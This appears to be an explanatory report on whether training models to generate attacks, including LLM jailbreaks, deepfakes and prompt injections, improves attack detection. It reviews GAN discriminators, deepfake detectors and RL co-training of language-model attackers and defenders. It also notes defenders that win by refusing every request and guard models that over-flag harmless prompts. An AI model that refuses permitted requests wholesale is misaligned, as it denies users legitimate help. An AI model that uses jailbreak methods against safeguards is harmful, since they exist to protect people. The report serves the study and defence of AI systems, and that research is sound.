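# Does training systems to generate attacks make them better at detecting attacks?

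## What it would mean for attack training to help detection

In this report, an attack is an input or output that someone makes to deceive a person or a system, or to make it misbehave. Examples include deepfake videos, spam messages and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers and companies now train models to produce attacks, mostly to find weaknesses before an adversary does. It is reasonable to hope that a model that has learned to make attacks has also learned to recognise them.

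Training a model to generate attacks can help detection by producing good training data for a separate detection model. There is much less evidence that the attack-trained model itself becomes a better detector, and the results cited for this often involve detection training as well.

### Three roles and four routes

An attacker (or generator) is a model that produces attacks, and a detector is a model that labels items as attacks or benign. A defender is a model that has to behave well under attack, for instance by refusing a harmful request, and it may do this without labelling anything. A chatbot that refuses every chemistry question is hard to misuse for chemistry, even though it doesn't distinguish attacks from benign questions.

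Attack training could help detection in four ways. One is same-model transfer, in which a model trains only to attack, sees no detection labels, and afterwards detects attacks better than it did before. Read literally, the report's question is only about this one.

A warm start is a weaker form of help. Developers take the attacker's weights, add a classification layer and train the resulting detector on labelled examples. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) did this with their news generator Grover in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. The attacker's weights may be a good starting point, but the detector also learns from the labels, and a further experiment is needed to measure how much of its ability comes from them.

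In co-training, an attacker and a detector (or defender) train against each other, each adapting to the other's latest moves. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one set of weights for both roles. They also had to include harmless requests, because a defender that sees only harmful ones can win by refusing everything. A gain from co-training might come from practice at attacking, from practice at defending, or from facing an opponent that keeps changing.

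In data transfer, the attacker's output goes into the training set of a separate model, and the attacker is not part of the final product. *EVAX* (2026), a system for catching programs that exploit a processor's internal workings to leak data, uses a generative adversarial network, in which one model, the generator, makes samples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The detector is a separate model, trained on the generated attacks that fool the discriminator. The discriminator itself is easy to mistake for a detector, but it has learned to separate generated attacks from real ones, and *EVAX* warns that it does poorly at separating suspicious activity from safe activity.

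If detection improves through data transfer, a developer can ship only the detector and keep the attacker private or delete it, but if the improvement comes from same-model transfer, the model they ship is also a capable attacker.

### Detection as a ratio

Suppose a fraction π of all items are attacks. Write a(x) for the probability of item x among attacks and b(x) for its probability among benign items. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an attack is

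πa(x) / (πa(x) + (1−π)b(x)).

Expressed as odds, this probability is π/(1−π) multiplied by a(x)/b(x). The first factor is the same for every item, so everything a detector can learn from the item itself is contained in the ratio a(x)/b(x). The best possible discriminator in a generative adversarial network has a similar form. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, shows that for anyone who knows both distributions exactly, flagging the items whose ratio exceeds a threshold catches at least as many attacks as any other test with the same false alarm rate.

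How strongly a feature indicates an attack depends on how often it appears in both attacks and benign items. Suppose 1% of items are attacks, and a certain phrase appears in 20% of them. If the phrase also appears in 0.1% of benign items, an item containing it has a 67% probability of being an attack. If it appears in 10% of benign items, the probability is 2%. Training a model to use the phrase in attacks can teach it the 20% figure, but not which of the two benign rates is correct.

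Generative knowledge can still help detection. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, meaning a detector that screens what goes into and comes out of a language model, built on the likelihood ratio. The model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how well a text fits the label "unsafe", then how well it fits "safe", and classifies by the difference. With the same weights, this beat asking the model for a one-word verdict on all five benchmarks compared, and raised the average F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right) from 0.79 to about 0.83. The comparison somewhat favours the ratio, since training had optimised the weights for that way of scoring. More importantly, the 40,000 training examples were divided equally between safe and unsafe text, so LLaDA-Guard models b(x) as carefully as a(x), which an attacker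 has no reason to do.

Even a(x) reaches the attacker in distorted form. Many attackers learn by reinforcement learning, in which attempts that succeed earn a reward. The usual version adds a penalty for straying from the starting model, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives where it ends up. The ideal result is the starting model's distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

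p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Two attempts that were equally likely at the outset, but whose rewards differ by 3β, end up about twenty times apart. Attacks that fail against the training target become rare in the attacker's output, however common they may be in the world.

Experiments have found that an attacker's attempts can become less varied during training, which is called diversity collapse. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other in three separate runs. By the end, the attacker's attempts at a given harmful request had 61 to 63% of the spread of the untrained model's, while its success rate kept rising. A companion paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a defender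 that adapted with one that stayed fixed. Halfway through the run, the attacker retained 89.1% of its diversity against the adapting defender and 49.6% against the fixed one. Tava attributes the narrowing to rewarding only success. Liu and colleagues saw an attacker without an adapting opponent settle on a few dominant themes, such as disinformation campaigns. These experiments measured the attacks and not the attacker's skill as a detector, so it remains an inference that an attacker that produces a narrow range of attacks would also detect a narrow range.

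Attack training teaches a model nothing directly about b(x). A language model's earlier training on ordinary text surely helps it judge what is normal, but the same model without attack training has seen the same text, so the benefit doesn't come from attack training. Attack training can teach a model about b(x) indirectly if it rewards the model for getting past a filter. The model then has to learn what the filter lets through, and in doing so it learns partly what benign items look like and partly where that one filter has blind spots.

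### The case for the attacker

That second channel is the core of the opposing intuition, an old and plausible one, that whoever makes attacks learns what gives them away. A spammer learns from bounced messages which wordings the filter catches, and a forger learns which pigments are wrong for the century. This kind of feedback shows how attacks differ from benign items, which is what a detector needs to learn, and it covers the hard cases near the boundary, where ordinary training data is sparse. Zellers and colleagues drew the same conclusion from Grover, which they called the best defence against itself.

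There is also some evidence from humans. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015) had 75 adults, in groups of five, take turns stating true or false opinions while the others judged them. Better liars tended to be better lie detectors, with a correlation of magnitude 0.47, which replicated an earlier result from the same laboratory. Two older studies, whose tasks involved no live interaction, had found no link. Participants' average accuracy was only 51.5%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The correlation also doesn't show that training people to lie improves their detection, since someone with a good sense of how a sentence sounds to others might do well in both roles without having learned one skill from the other.

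Researchers found less support for a similar link in language models. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that although models regularly outperformed people at generating text and images, they did worse than people at corresponding discrimination tasks and at answering questions about the generated content. Skill at generation and skill at discrimination were also more closely linked in people than in GPT-4. Those models are several generations old, so the gap may be a different size in current ones. The finding still shows that being able to produce something does not guarantee being able to judge it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model can use what it learns from attacking when asked to label an input, which a reward for successful attacks does not require.

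### Reading the numbers

The experiments use several measures, and a detector can score well on one and badly on another. Accuracy is the share of items that the detector labels correctly. When 1% of items are attacks, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that a detector wrongly flags. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random benign item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

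Attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim, differs from measures of detection because it depends on both the attacker and the defender. It falls to zero if the defender refuses everything. Two such rates are often not comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates must estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. A rate that counts the best of many tries cannot be compared with one that counts a single try, and a faulty judge of success can make either rate invalid. A drop in attack success after training is a good sign about the defender, but it does not measure detection.

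Detection is difficult mainly because attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 items (1%) are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of benign items will flag 90 attacks and 495 of the 9,900 benign items. About 15% of those 585 alarms are real.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument for computer break-ins. It assumes a small installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which are traces of intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one benign record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) runs a similar calculation for fraudulent calls. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through is right in 47.6% of its interventions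 if 1% of calls are attacks, and in 8.3% if 0.1% are, although its AUROC is the same in both cases.

Suppose that after attack training, the detector in the worked example catches 97% of attacks and flags 15% of benign items. It may only have learned to flag more items of both kinds, but its accuracy would still rise from 90% to 97% on a test set made only of attacks, and from 90.5% to 95.8% on one with nine attacks for every benign item. Among the 10,000 ordinary items, it would raise 1,582 alarms, and the share that are real would fall from 15% to 6%.

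AUROC gives some protection because it doesn't change when the alarm threshold moves. But it averages over thresholds nobody would use in practice, so it can hide how a detector performs at the low false positive rates a busy service needs. The most informative figure is the share of attacks caught at a fixed, low false positive rate, but it is often missing. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defences against poisoned documents in the collections that language models consult, and found twelve with no reported false positive rate at the threshold in use.

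### What a fair test needs

Testing the literal claim that attack training improves detection requires a matched control, a model with the same starting weights, data, size and compute but no attack training. Ho and colleagues call for a similar control in fraud prevention, a group with no defence, because some attacks would have failed anyway. Attack training also exposes a model to the many attacks it generates. If the control is not exposed to them, a difference between the two models could come from that exposure rather than from learning to make attacks. The cleanest control is therefore trained on the attacker's output as plain text but never rewarded for producing it.

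The test should also include kinds of attack that were absent from the detector's training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts to test simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. AUROC was 0.996 when test items came from the same datasets as the training items, and 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn from training and tested on it. Many of the datasets contained only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier could do well by recognising the dataset. A detector tested on the output of the attacker it trained with can take a similar shortcut by learning that attacker's typical phrasing.

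Benign items need as much care as attacks, and the useful ones resemble attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) studied detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads to divert it from its user's task. Some leading detectors had learned to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack, and flagged harmless sentences that contained them. Lek and colleagues found the same problem two years later. The false positive rate of one guard model, Granite Guardian, rose from 1.8% on harmless prompts with one such trigger word to 10.6% on those with three. Another, WildGuard, flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, although its average F1 on benchmarks that mixed safe and unsafe items was within a tenth of a point of the best.

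## The discriminator in a generative adversarial network

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), an attacker and something like a detector train together, and we can predict mathematically how good the detector can become. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method as a way to produce realistic data. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition driving both to improve until nobody can tell the counterfeits from genuine notes. According to the paper's theory, the discriminator ends up guessing which samples are real, although the comparison suggests that the police become very good at their job.

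### How the two networks train

The generator G is a neural network that takes a list of random numbers, z, and turns it into a sample G(z), such as an image of a face. The discriminator D is a second network, which takes an image x and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1. This number estimates the probability that the image came from the real data and not from the generator. Both networks train on one objective:

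V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random inputs to the generator. The first term is high when D gives real images a high probability, and the second when it gives generated images a low one. D's training raises V and G's training lowers it, which makes this a minimax game, a form that the jailbreak classifier DuoGuard later borrowed.

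The training algorithm alternates between updating D and updating G. To update D, it draws a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts D's weights to raise V. To update G, it draws fresh random numbers and adjusts G's weights to lower V. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step, the option that requires the least computation. The generator never receives the real images. The algorithm computes how small changes to a generated image would alter D's output, and uses that information to adjust G's weights.

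Early in training, the fakes are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly changes when G improves a little. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest having G maximise log D(G(z)) instead. If D gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, this change makes the training signal 99 times stronger. They also warn against training G for long without updating D, because G may then turn many different random inputs into the same output. Language-model attackers lost variety in a similar way in Tava's experiments with a fixed defender, described above.

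Only the generator learns to attack. The discriminator never produces an image, and at every step it learns from examples labelled as real or generated. Any skill it gains comes from co-training, which includes ordinary detection training. Same-model transfer would require the generator to do the detecting, but a standard generator takes only random numbers as input, so it cannot classify an image.

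### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. Write p_data(x) for the density of image x among real images and p_g(x) for its density among generated ones. V is then the integral, over all images, of

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)).

The best discriminator maximises this expression separately for each x. Setting its derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

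D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If an image has density 0.08 among real images and 0.02 among generated ones, D* is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 0.8. With natural logarithms, the expression is higher at 0.8 (−0.050) than at 0.9 (−0.054) or 0.5 (−0.069).

If the real images are the benign items and the generator's output is the attacks, 1 − D*(x) is the Bayes formula from the first section with half of all items being attacks. Training therefore moves the discriminator towards the ideal detector for one attacker at one moment in that attacker's training. It can be badly wrong about another attacker's output. Suppose a different forgery tool produces the same image with density 0.40. In an even mixture of real images and that tool's output, the image has a 17% chance of being real (0.08/0.48), but D* still gives it 80%.

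Now let the generator improve. With the best discriminator in place, the objective becomes

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and log 2 when they do not overlap. Lowering C(G) makes generated images harder to tell from real ones, even for the best possible discriminator. C(G) is lowest when p_g equals p_data. D* is then 1/2 for every image that occurs in the data, so if attack training succeeds perfectly, this detector does no better than chance.

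At that point, no detector could do better than the discriminator on images from its own generator, because nothing distinguishes them from real ones. But the discriminator also gives 1/2 to images that another attacker produces often and cameras produce rarely. A detector trained on that attacker's output would catch them.

Training does not constrain D(x) for images that neither the real data nor the generator ever produces. Both densities are zero there, so the expression is zero whatever value D(x) takes. A new kind of attack in this region might score 0.01 or 0.99, depending on how the network extrapolates.

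Actual training does not follow the theory exactly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the convergence result holds if both players can change their strategies directly as mathematical functions. In practice, the players are networks whose weights change in small steps, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not cover this case. A real generator usually does not match the data perfectly, so its discriminator keeps some ability to tell generated samples from real ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether that ability extends to other attacks.

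### Discriminators on unfamiliar items

Researchers have tried using discriminators for anomaly detection, where a model trains only on normal data and must then flag data that does not fit. Not every anomaly is an attack, but the test shows how a discriminator handles inputs that differ from its generator's output.

Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, quote a 2017 online answer in which Goodfellow warned that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things". The discriminator separates the real data from one specific alternative, the generator's output. Goodfellow therefore thought it would be useful for anomaly detection only where developers can make that output resemble the anomalies they expect.

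Haloui and colleagues' own experiments support the warning. They used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant in which the discriminator, called a critic, gives a score instead of a probability. On points in a plane, the critic gave many outlying points scores outside the range it gave to training data, which made it look usable. They then trained a critic on handwritten digits from 1 to 9 and showed it zeros, but its scores did not separate the zeros from the other digits. They suspect the cause is the number of dimensions, since each digit image has 784 pixels.

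The generator did better. Haloui and colleagues added an encoder, a network that converts an image into an input the generator can use to rebuild it, and flagged images that the pair rebuilt badly. They treated each digit in turn as the anomaly and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of anomalies a detector catches and what share of its alarms are right across all thresholds. The area averaged 77% over the ten digits, compared with 54% for an earlier GAN with an encoder and 33% for a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images without an adversary. Both comparison figures came from other papers, so part of the gap may be due to differences in set-up.

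This is closer to same-model transfer, because the network that learned to make fakes now does much of the detecting. A GAN's generator can do this because it attacks by imitating benign data, so it learns b(x), the half of the ratio that attack training usually leaves out. But if the generator fails to learn some part of the normal data, it rebuilds those items badly too, and Haloui and colleagues point out that false positives then rise.

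In *Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators* (2021), Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues tested whether discriminators could detect actual attacks. They trained GANs, varying the architecture, datasets and training method, then extracted the discriminators and used them to detect deepfake videos. Their baseline was *MesoNet* (2018), a purpose-built deepfake detector with reported detection rates of 98% and 95% on two kinds of face manipulation.

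*A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (Passos, Jodas and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that trained the discriminator alone first, and then together with the generator. The review lists a best accuracy of 92%, but accuracy was low on datasets not used in training. Combining several discriminators did not solve the problem, and the study concluded that a GAN discriminator was not a viable detector of deepfake videos.

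Purpose-built detectors also do poorly on unfamiliar fakes. *Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (2026) reports that MesoNet, with its original weights, correctly labeled 84% of real videos but only 20% of newer AI-generated ones, for an overall accuracy of 52%. Aduwala and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that adversarial training does not fix this weakness, but much weaker evidence that it makes the weakness worse. Comparing the same discriminator before and after it trained with the generator would isolate the effect of the adversarial stage.

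High scores on familiar fakes also need careful interpretation. Passos and colleagues describe a GAN-based detector that reached 100% accuracy on fake images during training. If those images came from its own generator, the score mainly indicates that the generator was failing to fool the detector.

### Attempts to make discriminators more useful

Some researchers think real discriminators work better than the theory predicts. Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, observe that a discriminator's internal features often separate normal items from anomalies well, although in theory the discriminator should end up guessing. Their explanation starts from the fact that a GAN trains on a finite set of examples, while its generator produces a continuous range of outputs.

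They analyse a Wasserstein critic, whose scores for two items may differ by no more than the distance between the items. They prove that the best critic gives each generated item the lowest score that this rule allows. If a training example scores 10, an item at distance 3 from it cannot score below 7. Generated items therefore tend to score lower the further they are from the training data. The proof covers only items that the generator can produce, so a generator that makes odd mistakes, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, helps the critic learn to detect anomalies. On this account, the flaws in a generator's attacks are part of the reason its discriminator detects anomalies well.

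To get more varied practice material, Han and colleagues trained three generators and three discriminators in randomly chosen pairs. The generators contained encoders, so they could take in an image and rebuild it. The anomaly score for an item x was usually

A(x) = L_r(x) + β · L_d(x),

where L_r is the difference between the item and its reconstruction, L_d is the difference between the discriminator's internal features for the two, and β sets the weight of the second term. The ensemble averaged this score over all nine pairs.

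Adding reconstruction error avoids relying on the discriminator's real-or-fake classification. It also avoids using a GAN to calculate how probable an item is, a calculation that *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020) calls "dubious at best".

The ensembles usually improved detection. For the strongest base model, average AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.868 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 0.766 to 0.869 on retinal scans. But with frogs as the anomaly, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.764, and another model stayed near chance on handwritten digits, at 0.496 alone and 0.525 as an ensemble. The ensembles also took about three times as long to train, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation. Giving the discriminator term more weight improved detection, which is better evidence that the discriminator itself contributes.

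One of Han and colleagues' datasets, KDD99, contains records of network traffic, 80% of them attacks. Following earlier work, they trained on attack records alone and treated ordinary traffic as the anomaly. A single GAN reached an F1 score of 0.960, and an ensemble of GANs reached 0.979. A one-class support vector machine, an older method that generates nothing, scored 0.795, and a deep model without an adversary scored 0.937.

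These GANs learned to reproduce attacks and could then tell them from benign traffic without training on any benign examples. This is possible when attacks resemble one another and benign items look quite different, because a good model of a(x) is then enough. It may not be possible when someone has designed the attacks to look benign. The comparison with the deep model suggests that most of the performance does not depend on adversarial training.

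Murase and Fukumizu (2022), in *ALGAN*, tried to meet Goodfellow's condition by making the generator's output resemble the anomalies. They argue that a standard discriminator is a poor anomaly detector because successful training leaves it separating two almost identical classes. They therefore also trained the discriminator on worse fakes, which gave it something to separate from real data once the ordinary fakes became convincing. Some of these were slightly degraded images, produced by feeding the generator random numbers with a larger spread than it had trained on. Others were images saved from earlier in the generator's training. The generator was trained in the usual way.

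The discriminator alone then served as the detector. Its AUROC was comparable to that of the best existing methods, and it made predictions 10 to 55 times faster than other image-based methods on a benchmark of industrial defects. In this design the attacker mainly contributes training data, and its poor output is more useful than its good output. However, the invented anomalies may not resemble the ones that matter. Škvára and colleagues raise this objection to a related method, in which nothing connected the simulated anomalies to real ones.

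### Reuse in 2025 and 2026

The idea has returned in work on newer image generators, many of them diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images step by step. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, trained a GAN on celebrity faces, kept its discriminator, and trained it further on 15,000 real faces and 15,000 faces from a diffusion model, all labelled. The discriminator had already learned to tell real faces from generated ones, so this does not test whether learning to generate helps.

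Kim and colleagues tested the resulting detector on nine sources of fakes, each paired with three collections of real photographs. Their headline figure is an average F1 score of 74.3% with one collection, but the averages with the other two were 50.8% and 41.7%. A detector that flags every image gets an F1 score of 66.7% on a test set that is half fake, as the one behind the headline figure appears to be.

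The additional training raised the discriminator's average F1 from 67.6% to 74.3% on one collection and from 24.8% to 41.7% on a second, but lowered it from 67.8% to 50.8% on the third. An existing detector scored 78.3% on the second collection.

Kim and colleagues conclude that discriminators trained for generation learn robust features for telling real images from synthetic ones. Testing this would require a comparison with the same network trained from scratch on the same labelled faces, which the study doesn't include. Its results give little reason to revise the 2021 conclusion. A reused discriminator can still do well on some images and badly on others, even after training on labelled fakes.

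Other recent detectors use the generator. Kim and colleagues cite DIRE (2023), FakeInversion (2024) and FIRE (2025), which pass an image through a diffusion model's reconstruction or reverse process and look for telltale inconsistencies. This resembles Haloui and colleagues' approach, which rebuilds an image and measures the error. Using the generator may also be more practical than reusing a discriminator, because a standard diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to an image and has no discriminator.

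## Deepfake detectors trained on manufactured fakes

Most deepfake detectors are separate networks that reuse no part of a forger. Researchers train them to distinguish real images from fakes made with a generator or an editing procedure. This is data transfer, so a good result shows that the forger's output is useful for training but doesn't show whether the forger itself could detect anything. Researchers can test whether a skilful forger supplies better training data than a crude one by changing the forger while keeping the detector fixed. The most important test uses fakes from generators absent from the training data, because new generators appear all the time.

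### One generator in training, many in testing

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on fakes from a single type of GAN, ProGAN. They generated 360,000 fakes with twenty ProGAN models, one for each kind of object (cats, buses and so on), and collected as many real images. During training they randomly blurred and JPEG-compressed some images to imitate what happens to pictures online. They tested the classifier on ten other generators, including other GANs, a program that sharpens low-resolution photographs, and a face-swapping tool.

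Wang and colleagues measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance was 50%. The detector version trained with light blurring and compression averaged 91.9% on the ten unseen generators. It also scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after they first wrote up their work.

These scores measure how well the classifier ranks images, and its decisions were worse. On face swaps, its average precision was 89.0%, but its accuracy was only 53.5% at the threshold it had learned in training. The best possible threshold would have raised accuracy to 80.7%, but finding it requires labelled examples of the new attack.

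Variety in the training fakes mattered more than their number. Average precision over all eleven generators was 81.3% when the training images showed only two kinds of object, and 87.8% when the same number of images covered all twenty kinds.

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested a version of the same classifier on images from a latent diffusion model. It correctly labelled 99.6% of the real images but only 3.1% of the fakes. The classifier had learned to look for traces that GANs leave and labelled images without them as real, making the real category what Ojha and colleagues call a "sink class". In terms of the ratio a(x)/b(x), it had learned a good deal about one generator's a(x) but very little about b(x).

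Their remedy was to learn less from the fakes by using CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, without changing its weights. One version of their detector converts an image into CLIP's internal features and checks whether the closest stored example is real or a ProGAN fake. Another trains a single linear layer on those features. On unseen diffusion models and DALL-E-mini, an open-source implementation of DALL-E, both versions reached 82 to 84% accuracy, compared with 53 to 58% for the fully trained classifiers.

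The most informative comparison is with a detector that also uses CLIP but trains all its weights on the same fakes. Its accuracy averaged 60.6% over 19 test sets, against 81.4% for the linear layer on frozen features. Training the whole model on one generator's fakes made it worse at catching fakes from other generators. The ability to detect those fakes came mostly from CLIP's pretraining on a broad range of images, which involved no training to generate attacks.

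### Simple forgers and trained ones

If a detector tends to memorise its forger's habits, one option is to make fakes that contain only the flaws common to many forgeries. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, did this for face swaps without using a generative model. They take one real face and make two copies, change the colour or sharpness of one slightly, shift and resize one of them, and blend the two:

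I_SB = I_s ⊙ M + I_t ⊙ (1 − M).

I_s and I_t are the two copies, M is a mask that covers roughly the face, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result shows the same person, with a faint seam and small mismatches like those a face swap leaves. Training a detector on these images and their real counterparts requires no actual deepfakes.

The detector nevertheless reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Celeb-DF, a set of celebrity deepfakes, 0.85 on a set of videos showing several people, and 0.72 on the harder Deepfake Detection Challenge. With the same network, self-blending raised the average AUROC over three datasets to 0.79, from 0.67 for an earlier method that blended pairs of different faces. Shiohara and Yamasaki attribute the improvement to fakes that are harder to recognise. Adding two-face blends to the self-blended ones lowered the score on four of five datasets, so extra variety does not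 always help. The method is also limited on fakes made without blending, with an AUROC of 0.69 on faces that StyleGAN had generated whole.

*Self-supervised Learning of Adversarial Example* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a forger, a network that pastes part of one face onto another. The forger learns to choose the part, blending method and blending strength that raise the detector's error. The detector has to spot the fake and also work out which choices the forger made.

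Chen and colleagues trained detectors on each of four kinds of face manipulation and tested them on three other datasets. Average AUROC was 0.669 for a plain detector, 0.769 for the full system, and 0.716 for the full system with a forger that chose at random. By this measure, about half of the improvement came from training the forger, and the rest came from giving the detector varied forgeries and requiring it to explain them.

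In another version, the forger could only apply general image operations such as rotation. Training it then made almost no difference (0.711, against 0.710 for random choices). An adversary's usefulness is limited by the set of operations it can use, which in this case a person designed.

Self-blending, Shiohara and Yamasaki's untrained forger, may have done better than Chen and colleagues' trained one. Chen and colleagues report 0.80 on Celeb-DF, while self-blending scored 0.90 with the same family of network. The two studies used different sets of test videos, so the comparison is only suggestive.

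Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GenDet*, found a smaller benefit from an adversary. Their detector compares two networks trained to agree on real images and disagree on fakes. The adversary alters the features of known fakes so that the networks agree on those too, which forces the detector to learn to separate them from real images again. The two-network design raised average accuracy from 88.0% to 93.2% on a collection of images mostly from unseen generators, and adding the adversary raised it to 94.4%. Zhu and colleagues did not test random alterations, so some of the last 1.2 points may come from variety alone.

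### Thousands of generators, or one that keeps learning

Researchers have since faced the same choice between variety and an adversary on a larger scale. Park and Owens (2024) chose variety in *Community Forensics*. They downloaded thousands of image generators that hobbyists had posted online, added some well-known ones, and collected 2.7 million fakes from 4,803 models. None of these models adapted to the detector that Park and Owens were training.

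Park and Owens's best classifier reached 89.2% accuracy on images from 21 generators absent from the training data, compared with 51.3% for Wang and colleagues' classifier and 54.0% for Ojha and colleagues'. A classifier that Park and Owens trained in the same way on an earlier collection of images from 140 generators reached 56.2%, although that collection also had far fewer images.

They held the number of training images at 100,000 and varied the number of models that generated them from 3 to 3,333, to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Detection improved steadily up to about 1,000 models and then levelled off. Detection of GAN images improved too, even though all of the models were latent diffusion models, many of them variants of Stable Diffusion. In another comparison, detectors trained on images from 1,000 randomly chosen models beat those trained on images from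 the 10 most popular models at every training-set size.

Park and Owens also found that freezing the network's weights consistently made detection worse, the opposite of Ojha and colleagues' result. The training data probably explains the difference. Ojha and colleagues used fakes from one generator, and a network free to adjust all its weights learns that generator's quirks. Park and Owens used fakes from thousands of generators, so there was no single set of quirks to learn.

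In *SPARED*, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test so far of whether an adversarial forger helps train a detector. The forger is an image editor that alters a real photograph according to an instruction. The detector is a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The two take turns training by reinforcement learning. The forger is rewarded only if it carries out the instruction and the detector misjudges either the original or the edited image.

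After a first round of training on fakes from the untrained editor, the detector was 72.1% accurate on the DeepfakeJudge-Detect benchmark. Bao and colleagues then compared several ways to continue. Further training on the same fakes raised accuracy to 74.3%. Fresh fakes from the untrained editor raised it to 73.7% at best, despite using more computation than the whole adversarial programme. One round with a trained forger raised it to 76.0%, and a second raised it to 79.5%.

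This is good evidence that an adapting forger provides a benefit that longer training and fresh data do not. However, the benefit took two rounds to show clearly. On a second benchmark, the detector scored 87.6% after one adversarial round, below the 88.0% from continued training on the old fakes, and 92.2% after two.

Bao and colleagues also tested the detector on wholly synthetic images from ten generators it had never seen. Much of the improvement still came in the round with the untrained forger, when accuracy rose from 65.7% to 84.5%. It then rose to 92.8% over the two rounds with the trained forger. For one of the ten generators, Janus, the last round lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 73.1%, perhaps because the forger had moved away from fakes of that type.

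Training against a badly designed forger left the detector less accurate than when it started. When Bao and colleagues rewarded the forger for fooling the detector but no longer required it to follow the instruction, the forger made smaller edits. The detector then trained on "fakes" that were almost unaltered photographs, and its accuracy fell to 66.7%. It correctly identified only 38% of real photographs.

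Even the best version raises many false alarms. It caught 88.8% of the fakes on DeepfakeJudge-Detect but also flagged 29.8% of the real photographs as fake. If 1% of images were fake, only about 3% of the images it flagged would be fake.

Nobody has yet compared the two approaches directly by training the same detector once on fakes from thousands of ordinary generators and once on fakes from a single generator that adapts. Both approaches work better than training on a fixed set of fakes from one source, and they could be combined.

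### Compression and resolution as accidental cues

Some of the gains and losses above may have little to do with forgery. Researchers often collect real images from one place and fakes from another, and the two sets then differ in file format, size or subject. Split each image x into its format f and everything else, c. The ratio that a detector learns becomes

a(x)/b(x) = [a(f)/b(f)] · [a(c|f)/b(c|f)].

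Suppose 95% of the fakes in a training set are uncompressed and 95% of the real images are JPEGs. The first factor is then 19 for an uncompressed image and 1/19 for a JPEG. A detector that checks only for compression will be 95% accurate on a test set from the same sources. But if someone posts a fake on a site that converts uploads to JPEG, the detector will divide the odds that it is fake by 19, and it will multiply those odds by 19 for a real photograph that is uncompressed, even though compression is unrelated to how either image was made.

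Zhu and colleagues trained a standard network on images from Stable Diffusion. It was 99.9% accurate on new images from the same model, but 51.9% accurate after the test images were moderately compressed as JPEGs. The drop could mean that the network relied on file format, but compression also erases fine detail that may contain real traces of generation. In either case, the detector would fail on most social media, where images are compressed when uploaded.

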